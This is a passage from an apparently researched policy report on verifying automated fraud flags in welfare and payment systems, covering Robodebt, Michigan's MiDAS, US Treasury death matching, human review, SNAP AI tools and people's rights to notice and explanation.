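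Agencies can reduce the first kind of error by matching on more details. The Treasury advises them to search with three identifiers, because a match on first and last name alone is much less conclusive. In April 2026 it added the Social Security Administration's Numident database, which covers everyone who has ever had a Social Security number, to its fraud-checking system. FedScoop's *Social Security database added to Treasury’s fraud-checking system* reports that agencies may use the database only to verify names, numbers and dates of birth for health and income programmes. The Treasury repeats in its notice about the database that agencies must verify a match and let the person contest it before they act.

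#### Payments to the dead

The Treasury also screens payments just before they go out. In July 2026 it announced that it had identified more than 4,900 payments, worth about $99 million, "associated with deceased payees" and had returned them to the paying agencies for review. By October it had reported about 13,500 such payments, worth $175 million, for the fiscal year. PYMNTS's *Treasury Screens 1.1 Billion Payments to Catch Errors Early* describes these as payments that would have gone to dead people.

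The July wording is more careful. Until the paying agency checks, a flag means only that a payment matched a death record. Flags are rare, at about one payment in 81,000, but their rarity doesn't show how many are correct. The Treasury could make that clear by publishing how many of the 13,500 payees turned out to be alive.

Agencies have good reason to stop these payments, since money sent to a dead person's account can be hard to recover, and a match on name, number and date of birth is strong evidence that the person has died. But returning a living pensioner's monthly payment looks very much like suspending a benefit. If it is, and if the 1988 Act applies to the match, the agency should have verified the death first. Agencies can reduce this conflict by checking death records weeks before the payment date, which leaves time to telephone the person.

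### How the UK states the duty

The UK has matched public records to find fraud since the 1990s through the National Fraud Initiative. Councils, health bodies and pension schemes submit their records, and the Cabinet Office returns the inconsistencies it finds. Under the initiative's code of data matching practice, a match needs investigating, and nobody may assume it is fraud, error or anything else until that is done. The body that supplied the record investigates and decides what to do.

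For example, a council might give a discount to an adult who lives alone while the electoral register lists a second adult at the address. The second adult may have moved out, or may be a full-time student, whom the discount rules ignore. The council has to find out which.

The Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014, the law behind the initiative, also bars officials from using the matching to find patterns in someone's characteristics or behaviour that suggest only a potential to commit fraud in future. That rules out much of what a risk-scoring model does. DWP's model for benefit advances is one such model, but it runs under other powers.

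The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits and flag any that appear to break an eligibility rule, such as the £16,000 savings limit for Universal Credit. The power initially covers Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. Ministers told Parliament that a flag from a bank would not be proof of wrongdoing, and that DWP staff would investigate it and make any decision about the benefit.

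A bank can confirm that an account holds £17,500, but it often can't tell whether the money belongs to the claimant, who might be holding it as treasurer of a football club, or whether it comes from a compensation payment that the benefit rules disregard. The American Act spells out these questions about access and use. DWP's staff will need similarly specific instructions, because "look into it" could mean anything from rereading the bank's report to asking the claimant where the money came from.

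### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency confirms how much someone earned but ignores when they earned it. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. Where the figures differed, it asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient didn't answer or couldn't find old payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

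Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight. A recipient may earn $100 a fortnight without losing anything, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight at a holiday resort for half the year. When the season ends she claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. A second worker earns $1,000 every fortnight all year, claims for the same 13 fortnights and falsely reports nothing. (The figures are invented.)

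| | Seasonal worker | Worker who hid income |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| True income in each benefit fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income reported in each benefit fortnight | $0 | $0 |
| Benefit received over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt calculated from the average | $5,850 | $5,850 |
| Debt really owed | $0 | $5,850 |

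A recipient with an income of $1,000 loses half of $900, or $450, each fortnight, which is $5,850 over 13 fortnights. The averaged figures are identical for the two workers, so they can't show which of them owes money, but payslips or bank statements would.

Before the scheme, departmental staff often got this evidence from employers. Under the new process, recipients had to provide it themselves, and some had to find payslips from several years earlier. The department had made about 20,000 of these checks a year, and at its peak the automated scheme started about that many in a week. The savings came largely from skipping the verification.

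Lawyers in the responsible ministry had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that calculating debts this way was inconsistent with social security law. The scheme continued until a recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared that the information before the decision-maker could not have established that she owed the money. The department stopped relying on averages alone that month.

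According to Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. It agreed to refund that money, drop the remaining claims and pay A$112 million more. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

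A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted these recommendations in full or in principle, a weaker commitment than passing a law.

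The main argument in the scheme's defence is that some recipients really had underreported their income. Large differences between tax and welfare records were a sensible reason to ask questions, and a proper check would have confirmed some of the debts. But the department didn't do those checks, so it couldn't tell which debts were genuine, and it refunded some that may have been along with those that were not.

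### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and treated discrepancies as fraud. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with employers' reports.

A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If they didn't reply within 10 days, or chose certain answers, the system found them guilty of fraud. The software also spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year, so someone who worked for five weeks and then lost their job could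 appear to have been working while they claimed.

The penalty could be four times the benefit. A claimant who had supposedly been overpaid $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 plus interest, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds.

When the agency re-examined its fraud findings from these two years, most of them were wrong:

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
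| Made by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 fully automated findings had put the share of false accusations at 93 per cent. On the later figures, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings were false accusations. The software's flags were right about 15 per cent of the time, close to the 13.9 per cent in the invented benefit search. At that rate, the flags might have been worth having an employee check, but they could not support penalties.

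Findings involving employees were better, though employees may have received different kinds of cases. Still, 44 per cent of those findings were wrong, so involving a person did not ensure that anyone verified the facts. Reviewers' deference to flags explains much of this.

Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. Its legislature later barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee must now examine the facts and independently determine that the person acted intentionally. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million that year. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) points out that one administrative decision started the system, but undoing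 it took nine years. He argues that the most important feature of such a system is who bears the consequences of its mistakes. In Michigan and Australia the people accused bore them first, so the agencies had little reason to look for errors.

Neither scheme needed advanced AI. Robodebt relied on division, and MiDAS followed fixed rules. An agency therefore shouldn't verify only the flags that come from machine learning, as it might if it used the White House memorandum's definition of AI. The 1988 Act might not have covered Michigan's scheme either, because a state that compares its own claims with employers' reports may not be using federal records.

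### Would the evidence survive without the flag?

Imagining a file without its score helps show whether the score was a principal basis for a decision. The same exercise tests whether an agency has verified a flag. If it has, the remaining evidence should justify the action without the flag.

The imaginary deletion has to include everything that only repeats the flag, such as the score, an automatic letter that quotes it and a caseworker's note that "the system shows undeclared income". For the seasonal worker in the Robodebt example, this removes the averaged income and leaves an annual total of $26,000 and her own reports of no income in the second half of the year. These are consistent, so there is no debt. If an investigator had obtained payslips showing $1,000 in each benefit fortnight, the debt would stand without the flag.

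The evidence must also support the particular action. Those payslips would justify reclaiming $5,850, but a fraud penalty needs evidence that the worker knew her reports were false. Without the flag, the file in a typical MiDAS case might contain only an unanswered questionnaire. A claimant who doesn't reply may be hiding something or may never have seen the message. Many programmes may lawfully stop a benefit if a claimant won't cooperate, but the agency should first confirm that the request reached them, and it should record the reason as non-cooperation, not fraud.

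The test can give the wrong answer if two pieces of evidence come from the same source. Suppose a funeral home types one wrong digit in a Social Security number, and three agencies copy the death record. An investigator who deletes the first match will still find two more records that agree with it, but all three contain the funeral home's error. Staff therefore need to trace each item back to whoever first observed the fact, and count items with the same origin only once.

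Some flags rest on nearly conclusive evidence, such as a prison's record that a claimant is in custody. That record would still be evidence without the flag, and a call to the prison to confirm the person's identity and custody dates may be enough to verify it. Verification is slow only when the agency has little evidence apart from a prediction, and acting quickly is most dangerous in those cases.

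### Case summaries by language models

Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it easier to fail this test without noticing. An agency can use one to summarize a flagged file for the caseworker. Suppose the file contains a risk score of 0.91 and a wage record showing that the claimant earned $900 in March. The model writes that the claimant "appears to have concealed employment during March, consistent with a pattern of misreporting". This sounds like the conclusion of an investigation, but nobody has investigated. Without the score and the summary, the only evidence is one wage record, which might belong to someone else or cover work that the claimant did report.

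In the benefit search, a flag multiplied the odds that a claim was wrong by 16, which made them 16 to 99, a probability of 13.9 per cent. A summary that restates the flag is equally likely to appear whether the claim is right or wrong, so it should not change that probability. If a caseworker mistakes the summary for a second, independent warning of the same strength, they will multiply the odds by 16 again, get 256 to 99, and believe there is a 72 per cent chance that the claim is wrong.

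Summaries can still save time if they help staff find the evidence. A useful summary would link each statement to a document and page, omit the score, and list facts both for and against the claimant. The caseworker would read the documents and cite them, rather than the summary, in the decision. An auditor can check this by searching a sample of decisions for sentences that staff copied from the model and checking what evidence supports each one.

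In May 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would use ChatGPT and other AI to analyse audit reports from all 50 states, the news agency AP reported. States, local governments, universities and charities that spend at least $1 million of federal money a year must file these audits. Those that don't file, or don't fix the problems auditors find, could lose funds. Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, said that until now audits had landed "with a thud" and nobody had acted on them.

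Reading audit reports is a better use of a language model than summarising a fraud score, because a human auditor has already examined the accounts. If the model reports that a state failed to check its clinics' licences, an employee can open the audit and see whether the auditor found the same thing. This takes minutes, whereas reading every report in full may not be realistic.

When asked how the department would guard against the tools' mistakes, Chiarello replied that officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information. That may address privacy concerns, but a model can misread a public document as easily as a private one. It could miss a note that the state had already fixed the problem, or mistake an earlier year's finding for a current one. AP also reports that the administration had admitted a major mistake in data it used to help justify a fraud investigation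 of New York's Medicaid programme.

The 1988 Act doesn't protect states and charities, because it covers only individuals and exempts the department's fraud matching. The department could set its own rule that nobody withholds money until an employee has read the relevant pages of the audit, confirmed the problem is unresolved and asked the grantee about it. When the model flags an audit as missing, the employee should search for it in the federal database where grantees file their audits before sending a warning, because the model may never have received the file.

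## Set up human review that can overturn a flag

Human review of a flag protects people only if the reviewer can act on what they find. Employees took part in some of Michigan's unemployment fraud findings, and 44 per cent of those findings were still wrong. An agency that promises human review therefore needs to show that its reviewers can reject flags and do reject false ones.

### What a reviewer needs

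*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) repeats an older warning from Wagner and colleagues that people may "rubber stamp" a decision prepared by software because they lack the "time, context or skills" to judge the case. Reviewers also need the authority to reject a flag and assurance that doing so won't count against them.

The EU's AI Act, available in the European Commission's online edition, covers part of this for high-risk systems. *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and *Article 26* requires the agency that uses the system to choose the overseers.

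| What a reviewer needs | What an auditor can look for | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to reject the flag | Files that reviewers closed without asking a manager | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output (Article 14) and have the necessary authority (Article 26) |
| Access to the underlying records | Logs of reviewers opening wage or bank records | None stated, though "necessary support" (Article 26) may include it |
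| Competence | Reviewers who can explain a flag and name the system's common mistakes | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output (Article 14) and have competence and training (Article 26) |
| Time | Minutes spent on each file | None in minutes, but oversight must match the risks (Article 14) |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Targets that give credit for clearing a false flag | None stated |

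The last need is easy to overlook. Suppose an office judges its reviewers by the money they save. In the benefit search with 57,500 flags, a careful reviewer closes about six files in every seven with no saving, while a careless colleague who upholds every flag appears to save seven times as much. Only the careless reviewer can expect a good appraisal, even though both have the same formal authority.

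Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. A supplier might comply by putting a warning on the screen, but that wouldn't show that overseers resist relying too much on the system. Amendments in 2026 weakened a separate duty on staff training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, only to help them develop that knowledge. The forum adds that the Act's core obligations did not change, so agencies will still need competent overseers when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

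### How many reviewers the flags require

An auditor can calculate whether an agency has enough time for review. If 57,500 flags a year take 30 minutes each, the agency needs 28,750 hours of work, or about 18 employees who each spend 1,600 hours a year on cases.

| Time per flag | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 28,750 | 18 |
| 6 minutes | 5,750 | 3.6 |
| 30 seconds | 479 | 0.3 |

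If the agency employs four reviewers, they have about six minutes for each flag, even if its written policy describes a thorough investigation. The auditor can work this out from a staff list before interviewing anyone.

Six minutes may be enough to check a flag about a payslip that doesn't match the amount a caseworker entered, but it isn't enough to obtain bank records or reach a claimant by phone. The agency can divide the time unevenly. Eighteen reviewers could spend 10 minutes on every file and another 40 minutes on the half that remained doubtful, for the same total of 28,750 hours.

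An agency that can afford only four reviewers should flag fewer claims. Four people have time for 12,800 half-hour reviews, so engineers could raise the threshold until the search produces about that many flags. The search would then miss more wrong claims, but the reviewers would have time to check which flags were right.

### Do officials defer to software?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without looking for evidence against it. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic decision support, draws on earlier research to suggest reducing the mental load on staff and holding them accountable for their decisions, since accountability makes them examine cases more thoroughly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) write in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely on software too much. For example, a reviewer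 with six minutes to read a long benefit file faces both a complex task and time pressure.

People can also trust software too little, ignoring its advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on excessive trust has mostly involved tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, while research on excessive distrust has mostly involved predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Whether a benefit claim is wrong is usually knowable, so excessive trust is probably the greater danger for fraud reviewers. However, much of the research on excessive trust took place in aircraft cockpits and health care, and welfare offices may differ.

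Officials may also defer to some flags and not others, following advice that fits what they already believe about a group and questioning advice that doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc examined this possibility, under the name "selective adherence", in a 2023 article on public-sector decisions cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024). For example, a reviewer might accept a flag on a young immigrant at once but look for an innocent explanation when the same flag appears on a retired teacher.

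De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on US pretrial detention decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely. Both patterns contributed to a wider racial gap in detention after the courts adopted the scores. Human review can therefore introduce bias even when the software's advice is the same for everyone.

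#### Child welfare workers who saw the wrong score

Field evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Starting in August 2016, workers on the county's child welfare hotline saw a risk score of 1 to 20 for most calls. They used the score, the call and the family's records to decide whether to investigate. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation if the model gave a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child would have to leave home.

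The county later discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often returning zeros, so some workers had seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the scores the county should have displayed and compared them with what the workers did. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

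*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a digest of AI research, emphasises that the workers could see the correct information in the county's data systems. When the model miscounted a family's earlier contact with child welfare services, a worker could look up the real history. This supports giving fraud reviewers the original wage and bank records, because a reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell that an input is wrong.

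The result is a limited guide to fraud review. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, so the workers rarely saw a badly wrong score. They also had the caller's account, which did not come from the model's data. In one of the digest's examples, workers investigated a family despite a low score, whereas a fraud reviewer must be willing to drop a case despite a high one. Dropping a case may feel riskier, because a missed fraud can later embarrass the reviewer, while a wrongly upheld flag may never be discovered.

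### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that reviewers are unlikely to protect people from bad software. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they depend on people to perform oversight tasks that research suggests they do badly.

Some reviewers defer too much. Police have followed incorrect advice from algorithms they were supposed to oversee and weren't required to obey. Green argues that giving people more discretion doesn't solve this, because they usually depart from the advice in the wrong cases. He cites US judges, who often deviate from algorithmic advice but typically make the outcome worse. An agency can then point to its reviewers to justify adopting a flawed tool, even though they don't correct its flaws. As Dedyaev summarises the argument,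 the reviewer may end up legitimising the software's output.

This matters even if the reviewers are good. If they wrongly uphold only 5 per cent of the 49,500 false flags in the benefit search, their errors still harm 2,475 people. If engineers cut the false-flag rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent, equally good reviewers would wrongly uphold about 248. An agency that responds to complaints by hiring reviewers without improving the search may be spending its money in the wrong place.

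The Allegheny study, which predates Green's paper, is evidence against the strongest version of his argument because it shows that experienced staff can sometimes tell when a score is wrong. Checking also differs from predicting. Someone who tries to predict better than a model whether a defendant will reoffend may have no better information than the model, whereas a benefits reviewer who obtains a payslip has better information and doesn't need to guess.

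Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents people on benefits, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the weakness of fraud software. In States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), she argues that frequent errors make human review more important, as long as reviewers know the software's limits. She also insists that officials remain accountable when a vendor's system fails. She and Green could agree about much of the practice, and neither would accept a reviewer's signature as proof that a decision is sound.

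Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the plan to democratic review. This is reasonable for fraud searches because an agency can test its reviewers on old cases whose outcomes it already knows. The agency still needs reviewers in the meantime, since stopping benefits with no review would be worse.

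Weak review does less harm when the government bears the loss from mistakes. Dedyaev gives the example of a Los Angeles County system that predicts who may become homeless so that the county can help them. If a reviewer approves a wrong prediction, the county may help someone who would have managed without help, but nobody loses a benefit.

### A test for rubber stamps

An auditor can use the search's precision and the override rate, which is the share of flags that reviewers reject, to calculate the minimum number of flags that reviewers wrongly uphold. If reviewers reject 10 per cent of the 57,500 flags, they uphold 51,750. Only 8,000 flags are right, so reviewers wrongly uphold at least 43,750, or 88 per cent of the flags against people with correct claims.

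The general rule is:

share of flags wrongly upheld ≥ 1 − override rate − precision

Here that gives 1 − 0.10 − 0.139, or about 76 per cent of all flags. Perfect reviewers would reject 86 per cent. A low override rate alongside low precision shows that the review isn't working.

The test can't show that a review *is* working. Reviewers who rejected 86 per cent of flags at random would have the ideal override rate, but only about 1,100 of the 8,000 flags they upheld would be right. So the agency also needs someone to recheck a sample of upheld and rejected flags without seeing the first decision. A small sample can reveal a severe problem. In an office that upheld 90 per cent of these flags, an auditor who rechecked 50 upheld flags would find at least 42 mistakes on average.

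The measure of precision also has to come from independent checks. DWP counts a flag on an advance as correct if an employee refuses the request. If the benefits agency did the same, its careless reviewers would lead it to report a precision of 90 per cent when the true figure was 13.9 per cent. The override rate would then look right, and managers might conclude that the software was accurate enough to give reviewers even less time.

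Agencies should also compare override rates between groups, but two groups can have equal rates and still be treated unequally. In the earlier comparison of two groups of claimants, the search produced 800 correct flags in each group, along with 3,960 false flags in group A and 7,920 in group B. If reviewers reject 80 per cent of the flags in each group, they uphold 952 in group A, at least 152 of them wrongly, and 1,744 in group B, at least 944 of them wrongly. To correct the search's bias, they would have to reject a larger share of group B's flags.

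Differences between reviewers are also a useful sign. If an office assigns flags at random, a reviewer who rejects 10 per cent and a colleague who rejects 85 per cent are probably applying different standards. A manager should read files from both before deciding who is wrong, because requiring everyone to stay near the office average would penalise a careful reviewer whose colleagues are careless.

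### Ways to design the review

An agency can ask reviewers to judge a file before they see its score. Buçinca and colleagues reported that "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. Having to decide first is one such step. Hiding the score helps less if reviewers only get flagged files, because they still know that the software flagged each one. Mixing in randomly chosen files, as DWP does for advances, deals with this problem.

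Another approach is to replace the score with a reason. If the flag reads "the March payslip shows $900 and the claim shows $0" instead of "Risk 0.91", the reviewer knows which document to open. The evidence on explanations is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled people, and a study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped users understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. A reason seems most useful when it names a fact that the reviewer can confirm from another source. "Address history contributed 30 per cent of the score" explains the model but doesn't help the reviewer decide whether the claim is wrong.

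Managers could also add flags they know are false. For example, they could take 200 old files that investigators cleared, change the names and dates, and put them in the review queue. If reviewers upheld 150, the office would learn that they were approving about three-quarters of such flags, and nobody would lose a benefit in the test. At 30 minutes a file, this would take 100 hours a year. Support for this method comes more from reasoning than from trials in benefit offices, and the method could backfire. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people rely on software less after they repeatedly see it make the same mistake, so many obvious false flags might lead reviewers to dismiss real ones. Adding some confirmed cases of error would show whether this was happening.

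A second review is most useful when the first reviewer wants to act against someone. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the AI Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Benefit agencies could adopt a similar rule. Suppose first reviewers wrongly uphold 4,950 false flags. If second reviewers work independently and make the same mistake one time in ten, about 495 wrong decisions would remain. If they read the first reviewer's conclusion and agree nine times in ten, about 4,455 would remain.

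Under the Allegheny rule, workers instead needed a supervisor's approval to drop a high-scoring case. That makes sense when wrongly dropping a case could leave a child in danger. If a fraud office copied the rule, reviewers would need extra approval to clear an innocent person but not to accuse one.

### AI checks on US food assistance

US states now have a strong financial reason to apply these ideas. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits. From October 2027, a state must generally pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the cost if its payment error rate is 6 per cent or more. The rate measures overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

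Several states have bought software to find errors. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards around it.

| State | Tool and cost | What officials or the vendor report |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | AI case reader, combined with written rules | 17,500 reviews in three months |
| Nevada | Risk scores from the software company SAS, about $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments found during the first two months |
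| West Virginia | The same SAS product, nearly $900,000 | Full operation expected by early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine learning, $4 million | Contract signed in September 2026 |

Michigan's results are hard to judge. David Knezek, a senior official, told state senators that the tool had caught more than $150,000 of potential errors. Blake attributes that sum to all 17,500 reviews, or about $9 per review. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes it to about 1,500 case reads, or $100 per read. The state hasn't disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case, and the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has requested records to find out whether the tool works.

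Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia emphasise that staff make the decisions. But Knezek described the Michigan tool as targeting the cases "most likely for fraud", although most payment errors are unintentional. A reviewer who expects fraud may read an ordinary mistake as a lie. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports that legislators asked for a vendor capable of "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations". The state should make clear whether the vendor can change a determination or only recommend a change. Florida's error rate rose to 14.61 per cent in the latest figures, but these end in May 2026, before the state signed the contract, so they don't show whether the software helps.

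The payment error rate also gives states a poor incentive. States Newsroom notes that the rate doesn't count eligible people whom a state wrongly rejects. A reviewer who upholds a false flag and turns a family away therefore doesn't raise it. States measure wrongful denials separately, and managers should give reviewers both figures.

#### What a simulation found

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates how much such tools might save if they worked well. The study uses real quality-control records, in which state auditors had already identified the errors in a random sample of cases. It compares a statistical model that ranks cases by risk with a hypothetical AI tool that reads the file and identifies a specific discrepancy. The AI tool's flags are simulated, so the study does not test any system a state has deployed.

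Much of the outcome depends on what the simulation assumes about each kind of review:

| Assumption | Review by risk score | Review of AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| What staff check | A whole category, such as earned income | One named discrepancy |
| Time | 10 minutes per category | 5 minutes per flag |
| Chance that staff correct a real error they review | 50% | 80% |
| Share of detectable errors that the tool flags | Does not apply | 80% |
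| Share of flags that are right | Does not apply | 80% |

Of the 48 mainland states and the District of Columbia, 27 started with an error rate of at least 6 per cent. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two together brought 26. AI flags alone did less because the imagined tool can't find an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. But they saved a lot of staff time. Where both methods reached the target, review by risk score alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

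Chohlas-Wood varied many of the assumptions, and the combination remained cheaper in most places. Assuming that ordinary category checks corrected 80 per cent of errors, as flag checks did, lowered the typical cost ratio from about 7 to 2.8. Assuming that each flag took 10 minutes to review instead of 5 lowered it to 4.2.

The simulation always assumed that 80 per cent of flags were right, but this share is the figure that has caused most trouble in real searches. If only 40 per cent were right, reviewers would have to check twice as many flags to find the same number of real errors, which would add about as much work as doubling the minutes per flag. If 13.9 per cent were right, as in the invented benefit search, they would spend 36 minutes on flags for each real error, compared with about 6 minutes in the simulation. A tool that compares payslips with typed entries may well do better than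 a general fraud score, but nobody should assume that 80 per cent of its flags will be right without testing it.

In the simulation, false flags also do no harm beyond the five minutes each takes to dismiss. Reviewers sometimes fail to correct a real error, but they never change a payment that was already right. Out of every 1,000 flags, 200 are false. If reviewers upheld 10 per cent of those, the review would give 20 households the wrong benefit; at 90 per cent, it would be 180. The results therefore apply to an office whose staff reject every false flag. Green doubts that staff can do this, and Michigan's earlier fraud system lacked that ability.

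Chohlas-Wood recommends first comparing AI flags with independent human assessments, then running pilots that measure how accurately and quickly reviewers resolve flags in their normal work. The pilots should also measure delays, requests for documents and access to the correct benefit. Michigan could start by publishing how many of its completed reviews produced a flag, how many of those flags staff rejected, and how many of the upheld flags a second reviewer would also uphold.

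## Tell the person and let them contest the flag

A reviewer can check a flag only against the records in the file. The claimant often knows what the file lacks, for example that the savings belong to her mother or that the job ended in June. She can supply this information only if the agency tells her what it suspects in enough detail for her to answer.

### Two letters

A usable notice gives the facts the agency relies on, where each one came from, what part the software played, what the agency plans to do, the deadline, and how to reply. This invented letter has almost none of that:

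> We are reviewing your claim. We may need more information from you, and the review may affect your payments. You do not need to contact us now.

This one, also invented, has all of it:

A notice dated May 13 could read, "We think we paid you $400 too much for March. We have not made a decision yet. You told us you earned nothing in March, but Harbor Foods reported to the state wage database that it paid you $900 that month. Its payroll office has since sent us a payslip dated March 27. A computer program compared your claim with the database and picked it out for a check. About six in seven of the claims it picks out are correct. Dana Ruiz, who works here, then read your file and contacted Harbor Foods. If the payslip is right, we plan to take $40 a month from your benefit for ten months, starting in July. We are not accusing you of fraud. If we have made a mistake or missed something,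 please tell us by June 12. You can phone Dana Ruiz, write to us or visit any office, and you can ask for a copy of the payslip. We will not change your payments before we have considered your answer. If we decide against you, you can appeal."

Someone who never worked at Harbor Foods can see at once that the agency has the wrong person, and someone who worked there in February but was paid in March can explain the timing. The first letter doesn't include the details either of them would need to respond.

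The agency can write the second letter only after it has verified the flag. If it needs the claimant's help before then, it can ask one specific question, such as whether she worked for Harbor Foods in March. If an employee clears a flag using records the agency already holds, the agency may not need to write at all, though people should be able to find out on request that a search flagged them.

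A clear letter also has to reach the person and offer a way to reply that works. Michigan's fraud questionnaires often didn't reach people. In 2026 the IRS sent notices to about 4 million taxpayers whose returns had missing or incorrect bank details. Bramwell (2026), in *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*, reports that the IRS told these taxpayers to use their online accounts, which most taxpayers don't have. They could also ask for a paper check by phone, but the IRS didn't mention this in the notice.

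### The right to an explanation in Europe

A customer in Austria, known as CK, couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract because software at the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that heard her case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

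In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person who faces an automated decision has a right under the GDPR to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the software used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this standard, because most people couldn't follow it.

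The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the invented tax example, a return with a new bank account and unconfirmed wages scored 0.62, just above the threshold of 0.6. The agency could tell the taxpayer that it would not have flagged the return if an employer had confirmed the wages. The taxpayer would then know to call the employer, which they could not have learned from the score alone.

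Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that claims this must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also found that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The same procedure would suit a government that wants to hide its fraud criteria, even though those criteria are not a trade secret. More importantly, this right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions under Article 22. If an employee properly investigates a flag before deciding, the person flagged may have no right to learn how the software produced it, though they can still ask for their own data and check it. Countries can also restrict these rights by law, including to protect criminal investigations and tax collection.

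Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the AI played in it. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and other laws can make exceptions.

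It isn't clear whether the right in Article 86 has taken effect. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the postponement to December 2027 covers the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. An agency could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so no system yet counts as high-risk. The agency's reading seems stronger, but an agency that sends letters like the second one above would lose little by assuming that the right already applies.

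### US courts and secret formulas

The US has no general equivalent, and the White House memorandum requires agencies to offer an appeal only "when appropriate". Claimants have relied on constitutional due process instead.

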